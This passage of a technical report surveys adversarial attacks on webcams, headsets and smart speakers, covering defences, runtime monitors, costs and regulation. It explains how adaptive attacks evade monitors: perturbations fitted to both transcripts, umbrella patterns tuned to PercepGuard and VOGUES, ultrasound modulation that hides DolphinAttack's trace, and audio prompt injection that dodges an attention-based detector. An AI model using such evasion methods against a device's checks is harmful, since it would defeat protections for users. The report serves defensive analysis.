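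For detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws horizontal and vertical lines across the picture and runs the detector separately on each side of each line. Any patch lies entirely on one side of some of these lines, so the other side is clean. If enough of a person is visible there, the detector still finds them. The program then combines the results and removes duplicate boxes. It doesn't need the patch's size or shape to run, although a tester has to specify them to calculate a certificate.

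ObjectSeeker reduced the detectors' normal performance by only about 1%. Depending on the test, it certified two to six times as many objects as an earlier defence, DetectorGuard. DetectorGuard had certified about 30% of the objects in one standard collection and 10% in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee is weak for auto-framing because it requires only that a correctly labelled box cover more than a chosen share of an object. A box around half a face could therefore pass, as could one many times too large. The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects, so a system could still count a poster as an extra person.

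The patches that Ma and colleagues used to hide faces would mostly fall outside these guarantees as well, because they put one on each cheek and the main results for both defences assume a single patch. A single mask large enough to cover both cheeks would hide most of the face.

### Do norm limits match what people see and hear?

Perturbations with the same norm can be unnoticeable or obvious. Spread over five seconds, a perturbation of norm 0.45 is a faint hiss 30 dB below the speech. If the attacker concentrates it in 10 milliseconds, it becomes a click only 3 dB below the speech. The norm also doesn't account for masking, so a sound has the same norm during a loud vowel as in a pause.

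Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies a round region around the input, with the same radius in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that use different noise to certify regions of other shapes. For sound, the obvious choice is noise that is louder where speech masks it.

Shamsaie and Modarressi come closest to this. They defended a spoken dialogue model similar to Moshi, which listens and talks at the same time, by adding noise to the model's compressed representation of the sound. Using 1,000 noisy copies, they certified in 47% of cases that changes of up to 0.5 in that representation would not alter the general meaning of the reply. They estimate that the largest radius they could certify corresponds to a perturbation 26 dB below the masking threshold. The attacks they tested were all louder, from 20 dB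 below the threshold up to the threshold itself, so the certificate covers none of them. The 26 dB figure is an estimate because they measured how strongly the model's first stage responds to changes but did not prove a limit on that response.

A version of the same model without a certificate did much better in tests. Training on the shaped noise reduced the success rate from 91.7% to 8.3% for attacks that force a chosen reply, and it added no computation when the model runs. The attackers knew about the defence, but better attacks might still succeed.

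Shaping the noise to a sound's masking threshold complicates the proof, which requires the same kind of noise for the original and the attacked sound. The threshold depends on the sound, and a device receives only the attacked version. Either the device would have to use one fixed noise shape for all sounds, which fits each less well, or the proof would have to allow for changes in the threshold.

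Even with a perfect measure of audibility, a certificate would not cover some attacks. Ultrasound and lasers can inject a command that is as loud in the microphone's signal as ordinary speech, and a phone on the meeting table can play a voice that everybody hears. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the general point in its title.

### What an earbud or a webcam could run

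The table gives estimates of the computing needed for one decision. The figures for the two patch defences are based on 36 masks for PatchCleanser and ten lines in each direction for ObjectSeeker, and a real design might use more.

| Method | Runs of the network | Suitable device |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 in use, about 2 more to certify | Earbud or phone, for a small keyword spotter |
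| Score certificate for a denoiser | 1 in use, thousands in the laboratory | Headset, but only for extremely quiet perturbations |
| Word voting for speech recognition | 16 | Phone or laptop, without a certificate |
| PatchCleanser | 36, and up to 1,296 if the answers disagree | Laptop, if it checks less often than every frame |
| ObjectSeeker | 41 | Laptop or conference camera, if it checks less often than every frame |
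| Median smoothing of boxes | 2,000 | Laboratory only |

A webcam whose chip can run its detector 30 times per second would need 67 seconds to smooth one picture with 2,000 copies. ObjectSeeker is more realistic because framing changes slowly, so the camera could apply it once per second. That would add 41 detector runs per second, and the chip would have to work a little more than twice as fast. *PatchCURE* (2023) is designed to further reduce the computation such defences need, for image classifiers.

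Manufacturers can get some guarantees more easily by putting a limit outside the network. The zoom limit on an auto-framing camera is one example, and a volume limiter on anti-noise is another. A headset could also mix a little of the original microphone signal into the denoiser's output, so that the denoiser could never replace speech with silence. The denoiser could still drown out the speech with gibberish, and the listener would always hear some background noise.

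## Can a device notice an attack while it is running?

Certificates cover only very faint perturbations, so a device may also need to look for attacks as they happen. A runtime monitor runs beside the model and flags suspicious inputs or outputs. Monitors catch many attacks that were not designed to evade them, and in some tests nearly all. Most do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the monitor in mind. The measurements below come from research models, not commercial webcams, headsets or smart speakers.

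### Transcribing the same sound twice

A slight change to a recording rarely alters what a speech recogniser understands, but it often breaks an adversarial perturbation. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a monitor on this difference. It transcribes the recording $x$, changes it slightly with a function $g$, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if

$$\mathrm{CER}\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

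Here $C$ is the recogniser and $t$ is a threshold. The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

In one example, the recogniser transcribed a perturbed recording as "hey google". After most of the changes were applied to the recording, it returned the original sentence, "this is no place for you". The first text has 10 characters and the second has 24, so the character error rate (CER) between them is at least 14/24, or 0.58. A single wrong letter in an unattacked 24-character sentence gives a CER of only 0.04.

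The team tried five ways of altering the audio. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and weakening the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. One keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands. The other, linear predictive coding, records only the shape of the vocal tract every few milliseconds.

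On 100 recordings, the monitor classified 98.5 to 100% of cases correctly for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 95 to 100% for an attack designed to survive room echoes. Accuracy was only 83 to 92% for universal perturbations, which an attacker would need for live speech. These perturbations garble the transcript without replacing it with a very different phrase, so the two transcripts differ less.

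An adaptive attacker has to make both transcripts show the chosen phrase $\tau$, by minimising

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\tau) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the transcript is from $\tau$. Hussain and colleagues report that the two rebuilding methods forced this attack to add clearly audible noise, and that simple compression and filtering protected less well. However, the people who designed the defence also designed the attack. The designers of an older monitor, which compared the transcript of a recording's opening with the opening of the full transcript, had also run adaptive tests. Other researchers later fooled it every time with very little added noise.

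*NCCR* (2025) describes a similar check for speaker verification, which decides whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The program rebuilds the recording from its spectrogram and compares how well each version matches that person's voice. The match score barely changes for a genuine recording but changes a lot for an attacked one.

Neither check is likely to notice a command injected by ultrasound or laser, because ordinary speech should survive the change.

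### Asking a second model

Perturbations often fail on models they weren't made for, so a device can also run several models and look for disagreement. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2019 system called MVP-EARS that cross-checks several speech recognisers this way.

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect from a single recogniser by running it in three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. The rounding errors hardly affect ordinary speech but often disrupt a perturbation. The monitor's score is the average word error rate (WER) across the three pairs of transcripts. If two transcripts agree and the third differs from both in 30% of the words, the score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3, or 0.2.

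The team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On English recordings, PVP reached 0.91 to 0.98 for two types of recogniser but only 0.75 to 0.86 for two others, including Whisper.

The table shows how PVP and three alternatives performed against an adaptive attack on German recordings, for one recogniser. DistriBlock measures how uncertain the recogniser is about its output. The first hybrid combines that uncertainty with PVP's score, and the second uses the uncertainty in all three formats.

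| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Adaptive perturbation, dB below the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 18.0 |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 | 0.69 | 14.5 |
| First hybrid | 0.99 | 0.63 | 8.8 |
| Second hybrid | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.5 |

The ordinary perturbations were 19 dB below the speech, and evading PVP required making them about 1 dB louder. Evading the second hybrid required noise slightly louder than the speech, but the monitor then did no better than guessing. Pizarro and colleagues point out that people would easily hear such noise, though that helps only if somebody is in the room.

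Comparing models may work better for denoisers. The perturbations that Schwarzer and colleagues computed didn't transfer from one denoiser to another, so a device running two denoisers would get very different outputs when one was attacked. An attacker who garbled both outputs would still trigger the alarm unless the two matched. The easiest way to make them match might be to silence both, but a device can check for silent output when the microphone picks up a voice. None of the studies cited here tested this defense.

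A check that needs less computation is to compare the loudness of the denoiser's input and output over time. The two should rise and fall together in a quiet room, but often shouldn't on a noisy street, because most of the input there is noise. This check would therefore suit home-office devices better than phones.

### Does the box move like a person?

For cameras, the best evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested patterned umbrellas against three monitors that check for implausible behaviour. The umbrellas shrink a drone's tracking box, which makes the drone fly closer.

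PercepGuard predicts the type of object from how the last ten boxes move and change shape. It raises an alarm if the prediction isn't a pedestrian. VOGUES runs a separate person detector and a network that locates the body's joints. It raises an alarm if the detector's box overlaps the tracker's by less than half, or if the body's movement looks unnatural. The table gives the average alarm rates across four trackers.

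| Monitor | Person without umbrella | Plain umbrella | Original pattern | Pattern designed for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not given | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

To evade PercepGuard, the team required the shrunken box to have a person's proportions. To evade VOGUES, the pattern also had to draw the second detector to the same place and make the joint network output the pose the person had before opening the umbrella. These constraints had little effect on the attack's success. The patterns' average success rate on video was 54% without them, 57% with the PercepGuard constraint and 48% with the VOGUES one.

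VOGUES still raised an alarm in half the adaptive cases, but it did so even more often for a plain umbrella. Making it tolerate umbrellas would probably let the attack through as well. The comparison isn't entirely fair to VOGUES, which is meant for trackers that follow many objects. Xie and colleagues had to adapt it and retrain one part.

The third monitor, VisionGuard, checks for sudden changes in the drone's own movement. In a simulation, it missed the umbrella attack at every threshold the team tried, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The test used only one attack sequence of about 130 frames.

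A webcam could use a simpler rule and reject any box that changes faster than a body can move. If someone 60 cm from the camera moves back at 1 metre per second, their box shrinks by about 5% per frame at 30 frames per second. An attacker who shrinks the box by 2% per frame stays within this limit but still halves it in 34 frames, just over a second. The attacker could do this with a pattern on a screen, but not easily with a printed one.

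### Do the sensors agree?

A laptop with a camera and two microphones could check whether a mouth is moving, whether its movement fits the rhythm of the sound, and whether the sound comes from the direction of the mouth. These checks would expose a laser aimed at only one microphone or a phone on the table playing a command.

Hidden noise that garbles the user's own speech would pass all three checks, because the user is talking. To catch it, the device would have to compare the user's lip movements with the denoiser's output. A command played from beside the user while the user is speaking could also pass. The check fails when the camera is off, and it could raise false alarms when people turn away or cover their mouths.

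Agreement between sensors doesn't prove safety either. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 garment with separate visible and thermal patterns that fools visible-light and thermal detectors at the same time.

Ultrasonic commands can leave a trace in the microphone signal. *DolphinAttack* models this signal as containing the command $m$ and a distortion proportional to $m^2$. If the command contains tones at 200 and 230 Hz, the distortion contains a tone at their difference, 30 Hz, which is below the range of human voices. If each original tone has an amplitude of 0.25, the 30 Hz tone is an eighth as strong as either. A monitor could look for very low-frequency sound that follows the square of the command.

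An attacker who knows about this test can remove the trace by changing the ultrasound's loudness according to $\sqrt{1+m}$ instead of $1+m$. Squaring then gives

$$B\,(1+m)\cos^2(2\pi f t) = \frac{B}{2}(1+m) + \frac{B}{2}(1+m)\cos(4\pi f t)$$

The filter removes the last term and leaves the command without distortion. A more reliable test would measure the ultrasound before the filter removes it, but this may need different hardware. These checks follow from the acoustics, and their detection rates would depend on the room and the microphones.

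### Detectors trained on attacks

A monitor can also be a neural network trained to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues) reports on a competition for such detectors. Participants trained their detectors on ten kinds of attack, and the organisers tested the detectors on four kinds, most of them new.

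The winning detector missed 0.19% of the attacked images and flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. It was a small network that learned to recognise each type of attack separately and then added up the scores. Another team's detector flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of attacked ones. Its main weakness was a grid of black lines drawn over the face, which a person would notice immediately. Its AUROC for that attack was 0.77.

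The organisers designed the attacks against a public face recogniser and didn't try to fool the detectors. They also altered image files, so the results don't show how well the detectors would detect a printed patch filmed by a webcam.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tests a different detector against an attacker who adapts to it. The detector examines a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output, because hidden instructions receive an unusual amount of it. When the attacker reduced this effect, the detector missed 31% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

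### Twenty-nine false alarms a day

A monitor that runs once a second for eight hours makes 28,800 checks. If 0.1% of ordinary checks trigger it, the user gets about 29 false alarms a day. At the competition winner's rate of 3.47%, the user would get about 1,000.

Requiring several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the checks were independent, because the cause of a false alarm, such as an open umbrella or a strange hum, usually lasts longer than a second. If the checks were independent, the probability of two false alarms in a row would be $0.001^2$, or one in a million. Suppose instead that each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, with the overall rate still at 0.1%. False alarms then come in runs of five on average, so there are about six runs a day.

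| Alarms in a row required | False warnings if checks are independent | False warnings if 80% of false alarms continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 a day | 5.8 a day |
| 2 | One in 35 days | 4.6 a day |
| 3 | One in 95 years | 3.7 a day |

The rule also delays detection. A voice command may end before the third check, and an attacker who knows the rule can pause after every two seconds. Spacing the checks further apart makes them more independent but lengthens the delay.

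Small tests can't show that a monitor raises few enough false alarms for daily use. A monitor that raises none on 100 recordings could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which is about 850 false alarms a day if it checks once a second for eight hours. To show with 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one a week, a tester needs about 600,000 independent checks without a false alarm. That takes three weeks of eight-hour days, and considerably longer if neighbouring checks are correlated.

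Most alarms are also false because real attacks are rare. In the attention detector's adaptive test, 90% of its alarms were correct. If that test had equal numbers of attacked and ordinary recordings, the detector flagged about 7.7% of the ordinary ones. In a home where one recording in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would then be correct.

### Blunting an attack without detecting it

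A defence that runs all the time raises no alarms, but its side effects are constant. The white noise that Schwarzer and colleagues tried, for example, helped only at levels that also harmed normal output. Without an attack, the denoisers raised short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) by only about 0.044 on average, so if the added noise lowers STOI by more than that, listeners would understand more with the denoiser switched off.

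Purifiers such as DiffPure and AudioPure use a diffusion model to remove the perturbation before the main model runs. The 2025 face-recognition competition compared other methods in its resilience track, where recognisers had to keep working under attack.

| Defence | Error rate without an attack | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the picture | 4.1% | 30.8% |
| Restoring the picture with a neural network | 12.9% | 35.4% |
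| Adversarial training | 39.2% | 52.5% |

Blurring ranked first, but the three recognisers weren't equally good to begin with, so the ranking is weak evidence about the defences themselves. Neural restoration did better against one attack that concentrates its changes in small areas to prevent recognition, with 28% of attempts succeeding compared with 41% for blurring. The recogniser with adversarial training did badly even on clean pictures, which suggests a problem with that model.

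Adversarial training might still help a denoiser. The developer would look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in D(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

so that the denoiser practises on the worst perturbation the training program can find. If the program takes ten steps to find each perturbation, training costs roughly eleven times as much. Schwarzer and colleagues used 5,000 to 20,000 steps in their attacks, so a denoiser that resists ten-step attacks might still fail against theirs. They didn't test this defence. Pizarro and colleagues also warn that adversarial training often makes speech recognisers worse on ordinary speech.

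If a device chooses its model at random, the attacker has to guess which one it will use. Pizarro and colleagues tried this by picking one of their three number formats at random for each recording. Depending on the recogniser and the attack, between 34% and 88% of perturbed recordings still produced exactly the attacker's sentence. They could expect at least a third to succeed even if each perturbation worked only in the format it was computed for, and many worked in other formats too. Attacks computed for all three formats together succeeded every time.

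Schwarzer and colleagues suggest switching between denoisers, which differ from one another much more than number formats do. With four denoisers, a perturbation fitted to one would work about a quarter of the time. An attacker with all four sets of weights could try to fit one perturbation to all of them, but no one has tested whether this is possible under a strict limit on audibility.

### Delay, battery and memory

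A monitor that runs the main model twice roughly doubles the computation. In Hussain and colleagues' tests on a server processor, transcribing a recording with DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds on average, and changing the recording for the second transcription took between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds. The two transcriptions can run at the same time, which limits the delay but doesn't save battery. PVP took 0.08 seconds per recording on a data-centre graphics processor. An older method, which keeps adding noise until the transcript changes, took 7.4 seconds.

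A smart speaker can wait for a check before it obeys a command, but a headset can't pause a call in the same way. It would have to run the monitor alongside the denoiser and let the first moments of garbled speech through. Similarly, Xie and colleagues rule out one defence for drones because it cleans each picture by repeated gradient calculations, which are too slow for live tracking.

Memory is also a limit for small devices. At 4 bytes per parameter, Demucs takes up 134 megabytes and MP-SENet takes up 9. Storing all four denoisers that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked would take about 219 megabytes, which is probably far too much for an earbud but might fit on a laptop.

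Checking less often saves power. If a headset runs a second, equally demanding denoiser for one second in every ten, it adds about 10% to the denoising computation. But an attack could then last nine seconds before the next check, and a two-second command would overlap with a check only about 30% of the time.

### What to do after an alarm

The obvious response to an attack on a denoiser is to pass the microphone signal through unprocessed. The attacked speech is still intelligible before denoising, so bypassing the denoiser removes most of the harm. However, the other person then hears the background noise, including any private conversation nearby. In very loud surroundings, switching to a different denoiser would be better. A hearing aid should still amplify the sound as usual, and any device should make the change gradually to avoid a sudden jump in volume.

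A camera that suspects an attack could return to its widest view. This keeps the user in the picture but may also show family members, documents or an unmade bed. A camera with a horizontal view of 95 degrees takes in about 4.4 metres of a wall 2 metres away. A false alarm could therefore bring other people into the picture automatically, which almost nobody in the survey by Golap and colleagues wanted.

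Switching automatically to a wide view when the monitor detects an attack also helps attackers who want to see the room, because they can set off the monitor deliberately with a crude pattern. It would be safer to hold the last trustworthy crop for a few seconds and then switch to a fixed view the user chose beforehand. The user might move out of the picture, but nobody else would appear in it unexpectedly.

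Smart speakers can match the response to the risk. If a request to play music triggers an attack alarm, the speaker can obey anyway, since a mistake does little harm. Before it unlocks a door, it should ask for a PIN rather than a spoken "yes", because an attacker who can inject one command can probably inject the "yes" too.

A device should also tell the user what it has changed, for example "noise removal is off", which is true even if the alarm was false. A warning of an attack would usually be wrong, and after 29 such warnings in a day most people would switch the monitor off.

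## Do laws and standards require robustness testing of these devices?

As of October 2026, no law in the EU, the UK or the US appears to require the maker of an ordinary webcam, headset or smart speaker to test it against adversarial perturbations. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its article on adversarial examples covers only high-risk AI systems and won't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028.

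Most of the rules that already apply cover passwords, software updates and the handling of security flaws. They make devices harder to break into, but an adversarial perturbation works without a break-in because it enters through the microphone or lens like any other sound or light. A headset could therefore meet all of these rules and still turn speech into gibberish when somebody plays the right noise.

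### What Article 15 asks for

The AI Act uses the word "robustness" differently from researchers. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, in the fifth paragraph. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to make the model fail.

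Adversarial training or a runtime monitor could both count as a measure against attacks under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but the article doesn't specify an attack method, a perturbation size or a pass mark. Providers have to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, but neither article sets a metric for accuracy under attack. The Commission only has to encourage others to develop benchmarks. A provider could therefore run a weak attack, see it fail and report that the system is resilient, and Article 15 alone wouldn't show why this is poor evidence. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research.

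### Would a webcam or headset count as high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. It is high-risk because of the product if it is a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and that product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body.

Auto-framing almost certainly does not meet the first condition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, in ways unrelated to safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

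Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) had interpreted "endanger" narrowly, excluding inconvenience, minor loss of service, reputational harm and purely financial loss. A camera that frames the wrong person, or a headset that ruins a business call, would normally cause only these harms. In the draft, the Commission expects most AI in smart home appliances to fall outside the definition for the same reason, but names smart door locks as a possible exception.

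The second condition also makes it hard to classify a wireless headset as high-risk. EU radio-equipment law lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products. Some products need an outside assessment for other reasons, such as interference with other radio signals, but under the Omnibus an assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety doesn't meet the condition. A webcam that connects only by USB isn't radio equipment, so that law doesn't cover it.

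The other route covers a list of sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A camera that only detects faces and bodies does none of these, but a conference camera that identified people by name or inferred their mood would need a separate analysis.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for them were late. The table lists the new dates alongside those for the EU's cybersecurity rules.

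| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for the listed sensitive uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

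If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the last date, 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the neural network through a firmware update might be such a change.

The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which other product laws already protect people equally well, and may then limit Article 15 for the products those laws cover.

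### The Cyber Resilience Act and the radio rules

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more consumer devices than the high-risk part of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the law applies to products with a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. A USB or Bluetooth connection is enough.

From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, design products securely and manage vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's legal summary *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Manufacturers must also test their products' security regularly, but this duty is general, and a maker could fulfil it by looking for software flaws without attacking the model.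 The Act's recitals mention adversarial attacks as something to consider in the risk assessment, but only for high-risk AI systems.

Products on sale before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The reporting duty covers these products too. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

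A laboratory attack, such as researchers playing a hidden command to their own smart speaker, wouldn't trigger this deadline. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that there must be reliable evidence that somebody exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A burglar's attack on a stranger's speaker might meet that test, if a model's weakness to perturbations counts as a "vulnerability". It seems to, because the Act's definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

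Wireless products have had to meet separate requirements since August 2025, under a supplement to the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. Internet-connected radio equipment must not harm networks, must protect personal data if it can process any, and must guard against fraud if it can transfer money. The data requirement also covers wearables that don't connect to the internet. Manufacturers can use the EN 18031 standards to show that they comply. These standards cover security measures including access control, secure updates and encrypted communication, but they don't require perturbation tests.

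A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity covers them. How closely a manufacturer must examine perturbations may then depend on its own risk assessment.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer products since 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to explain how to report security problems and how long they will provide security updates. These duties do not cover model accuracy.

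The law covers products that can connect to the internet and some that connect only to other devices. It probably covers an earbud that can pair with a phone and a laptop at once, but it may not cover a plain USB webcam that connects to one computer at a time.

In January 2025, the British government also published a voluntary code of practice for AI security, which does address adversarial attacks. The code became the basis for a European standard described below.

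### The United States and hearing-aid software

The US has no general federal law that sets security requirements for webcams or headsets. The Cyber Trust Mark, a federal label for secure wireless products, is voluntary. California requires devices that connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, to have "reasonable" security features against unauthorised access. The Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company for deceiving consumers if it advertised its camera as resistant to attack without evidence, but companies don't have to make that claim.

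Medical functions are different because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before sale. On 12 September 2024, the FDA (2024) authorised Apple's Hearing Aid Feature, software that amplifies sound through compatible earbuds for adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss, who adjust it themselves. The decision created a new class of device, air-conduction hearing aid software, with its own safety requirements. In July 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Meta's "Hearing assist" in the same class.

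The Apple order lists three risks: sound that is too loud, sound that is too weak, and wrong or delayed treatment because of poor design or misuse. To control them, the maker needs clinical data on the self-fitting method, measurements of the amplified sound, evidence that users can follow the instructions, and software testing with a hazard analysis. The FDA reports that in Apple's clinical study, the software performed comparably on amplification in the ear canal and on understanding speech in noise. The study tested the software under ordinary conditions, which are the baseline in the test plan described earlier.

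The order doesn't list cybersecurity or adversarial inputs among its risks or special requirements. Reviewers may still have considered them, because US law separately requires cybersecurity information for medical devices that can connect to the internet. The order also doesn't describe a neural network, so there may not have been one to attack.

The maker must describe its safeguards against signal-processing failures and explain how the hearing software interacts with the device's other audio functions, and this requirement could still be useful here. If a neural denoiser ran before the amplifier, a careful hazard analysis would include garbled speech, but it might not include deliberate garbling, depending on the maker and the reviewer. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion among the threats to consider, but guidance isn't binding.

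The FDA also approved a plan that lets Apple make certain changes without a new application. Such a plan must include acceptance criteria for each change. A maker that expects to replace its denoiser could add an attack test to those criteria, so every new network would have to pass it.

### What the technical documents ask for

**ETSI EN 303 645** (version 3.1.3, September 2024) is the European baseline for the security of connected consumer devices and the source of the UK's three duties. One provision requires software to validate the data it receives through user interfaces and networks. This catches malformed data, such as text where the program expects a number, but it would not catch a perturbed recording, which is valid audio. Another provision requires manufacturers to tell users about every external sensor, including cameras and microphones, which helps people know what an attacker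 could reach.

**ETSI EN 304 223** is the baseline standard for AI itself and was developed from the British code of practice. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard, version 2.1.1, in December 2025. It calls for developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and to test models before release as part of a security assessment. Of the documents described here, it is the closest match to the attacks in earlier sections. But its principles cover AI systems in general, and it doesn't specify how loud a perturbation to try on a denoiser or how far a crop may drift. It also isn't a legal requirement by itself.

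**ISO/IEC 24029** covers neural network robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which include interval bounds. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still in development in 2025. The series helps testers choose and document a method, but testers decide for themselves which perturbations matter and what result is good enough.

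**NIST AI 100-2**, whose 2025 edition replaced one from January 2024, is the source of many terms used in this report. It classifies attacks and defences so that manufacturers and laboratories can use terms such as "black-box evasion" consistently, but it contains no pass/fail test for products.

### Two products

The first product is a USB webcam with auto-framing and no radio. The second is a Bluetooth earbud with a neural denoiser and a hearing-aid mode.

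| Rules | Webcam | Earbud |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Almost certainly no | Possibly, from August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes for the ordinary earbud, no for a medical device |
| EU radio rules | No | Probably, for the ordinary earbud |
| UK product security | Perhaps not | Probably |
| US review before sale | No security review | FDA review of the hearing-aid mode |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the webcam's maker to assess and manage cybersecurity risks. For example, the maker should prevent anyone from installing altered firmware. It can choose whether to try printed patches, measure how far they move the crop, or show the camera a face on a wall screen. The product can still be legal in all three markets if the maker skips all of these tests.

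The earbud is harder to classify because the same hardware can be a consumer product and part of a medical device. In the EU, hearing aids normally need an assessment by an outside body, so they would meet the second condition for high-risk status. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the AI Act then adds requirements to those in the medical-device rules.

Whether the first condition is met depends on where the AI is. If the hearing-aid software uses a neural network and the maker sells it as a medical device in its own right, the AI system is itself the regulated product and Article 15 should apply. If the hearing-aid mode uses conventional amplification and the denoiser works only on phone calls, the denoiser looks like a convenience function. A denoiser that cleans up sound for the amplifier is harder to classify. The maker could call it performance optimisation,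 but it could cause injury by making a wearer miss a warning. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, so the classification may depend on evidence about how the denoiser fails.

If Article 15 of the AI Act applies, the maker can't rely on the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy it, because medical devices are exempt from that law. The maker would have to address adversarial inputs under the AI Act directly, "where appropriate", but would still choose the masking limit, the strength of the attack, the rooms and the number of trials. Until August 2028, the AI Act doesn't require any of these tests for the earbud, and the medical-device rules in the EU and the US let the maker decide in its risk analysis whether deliberate noise is a hazard worth testing.
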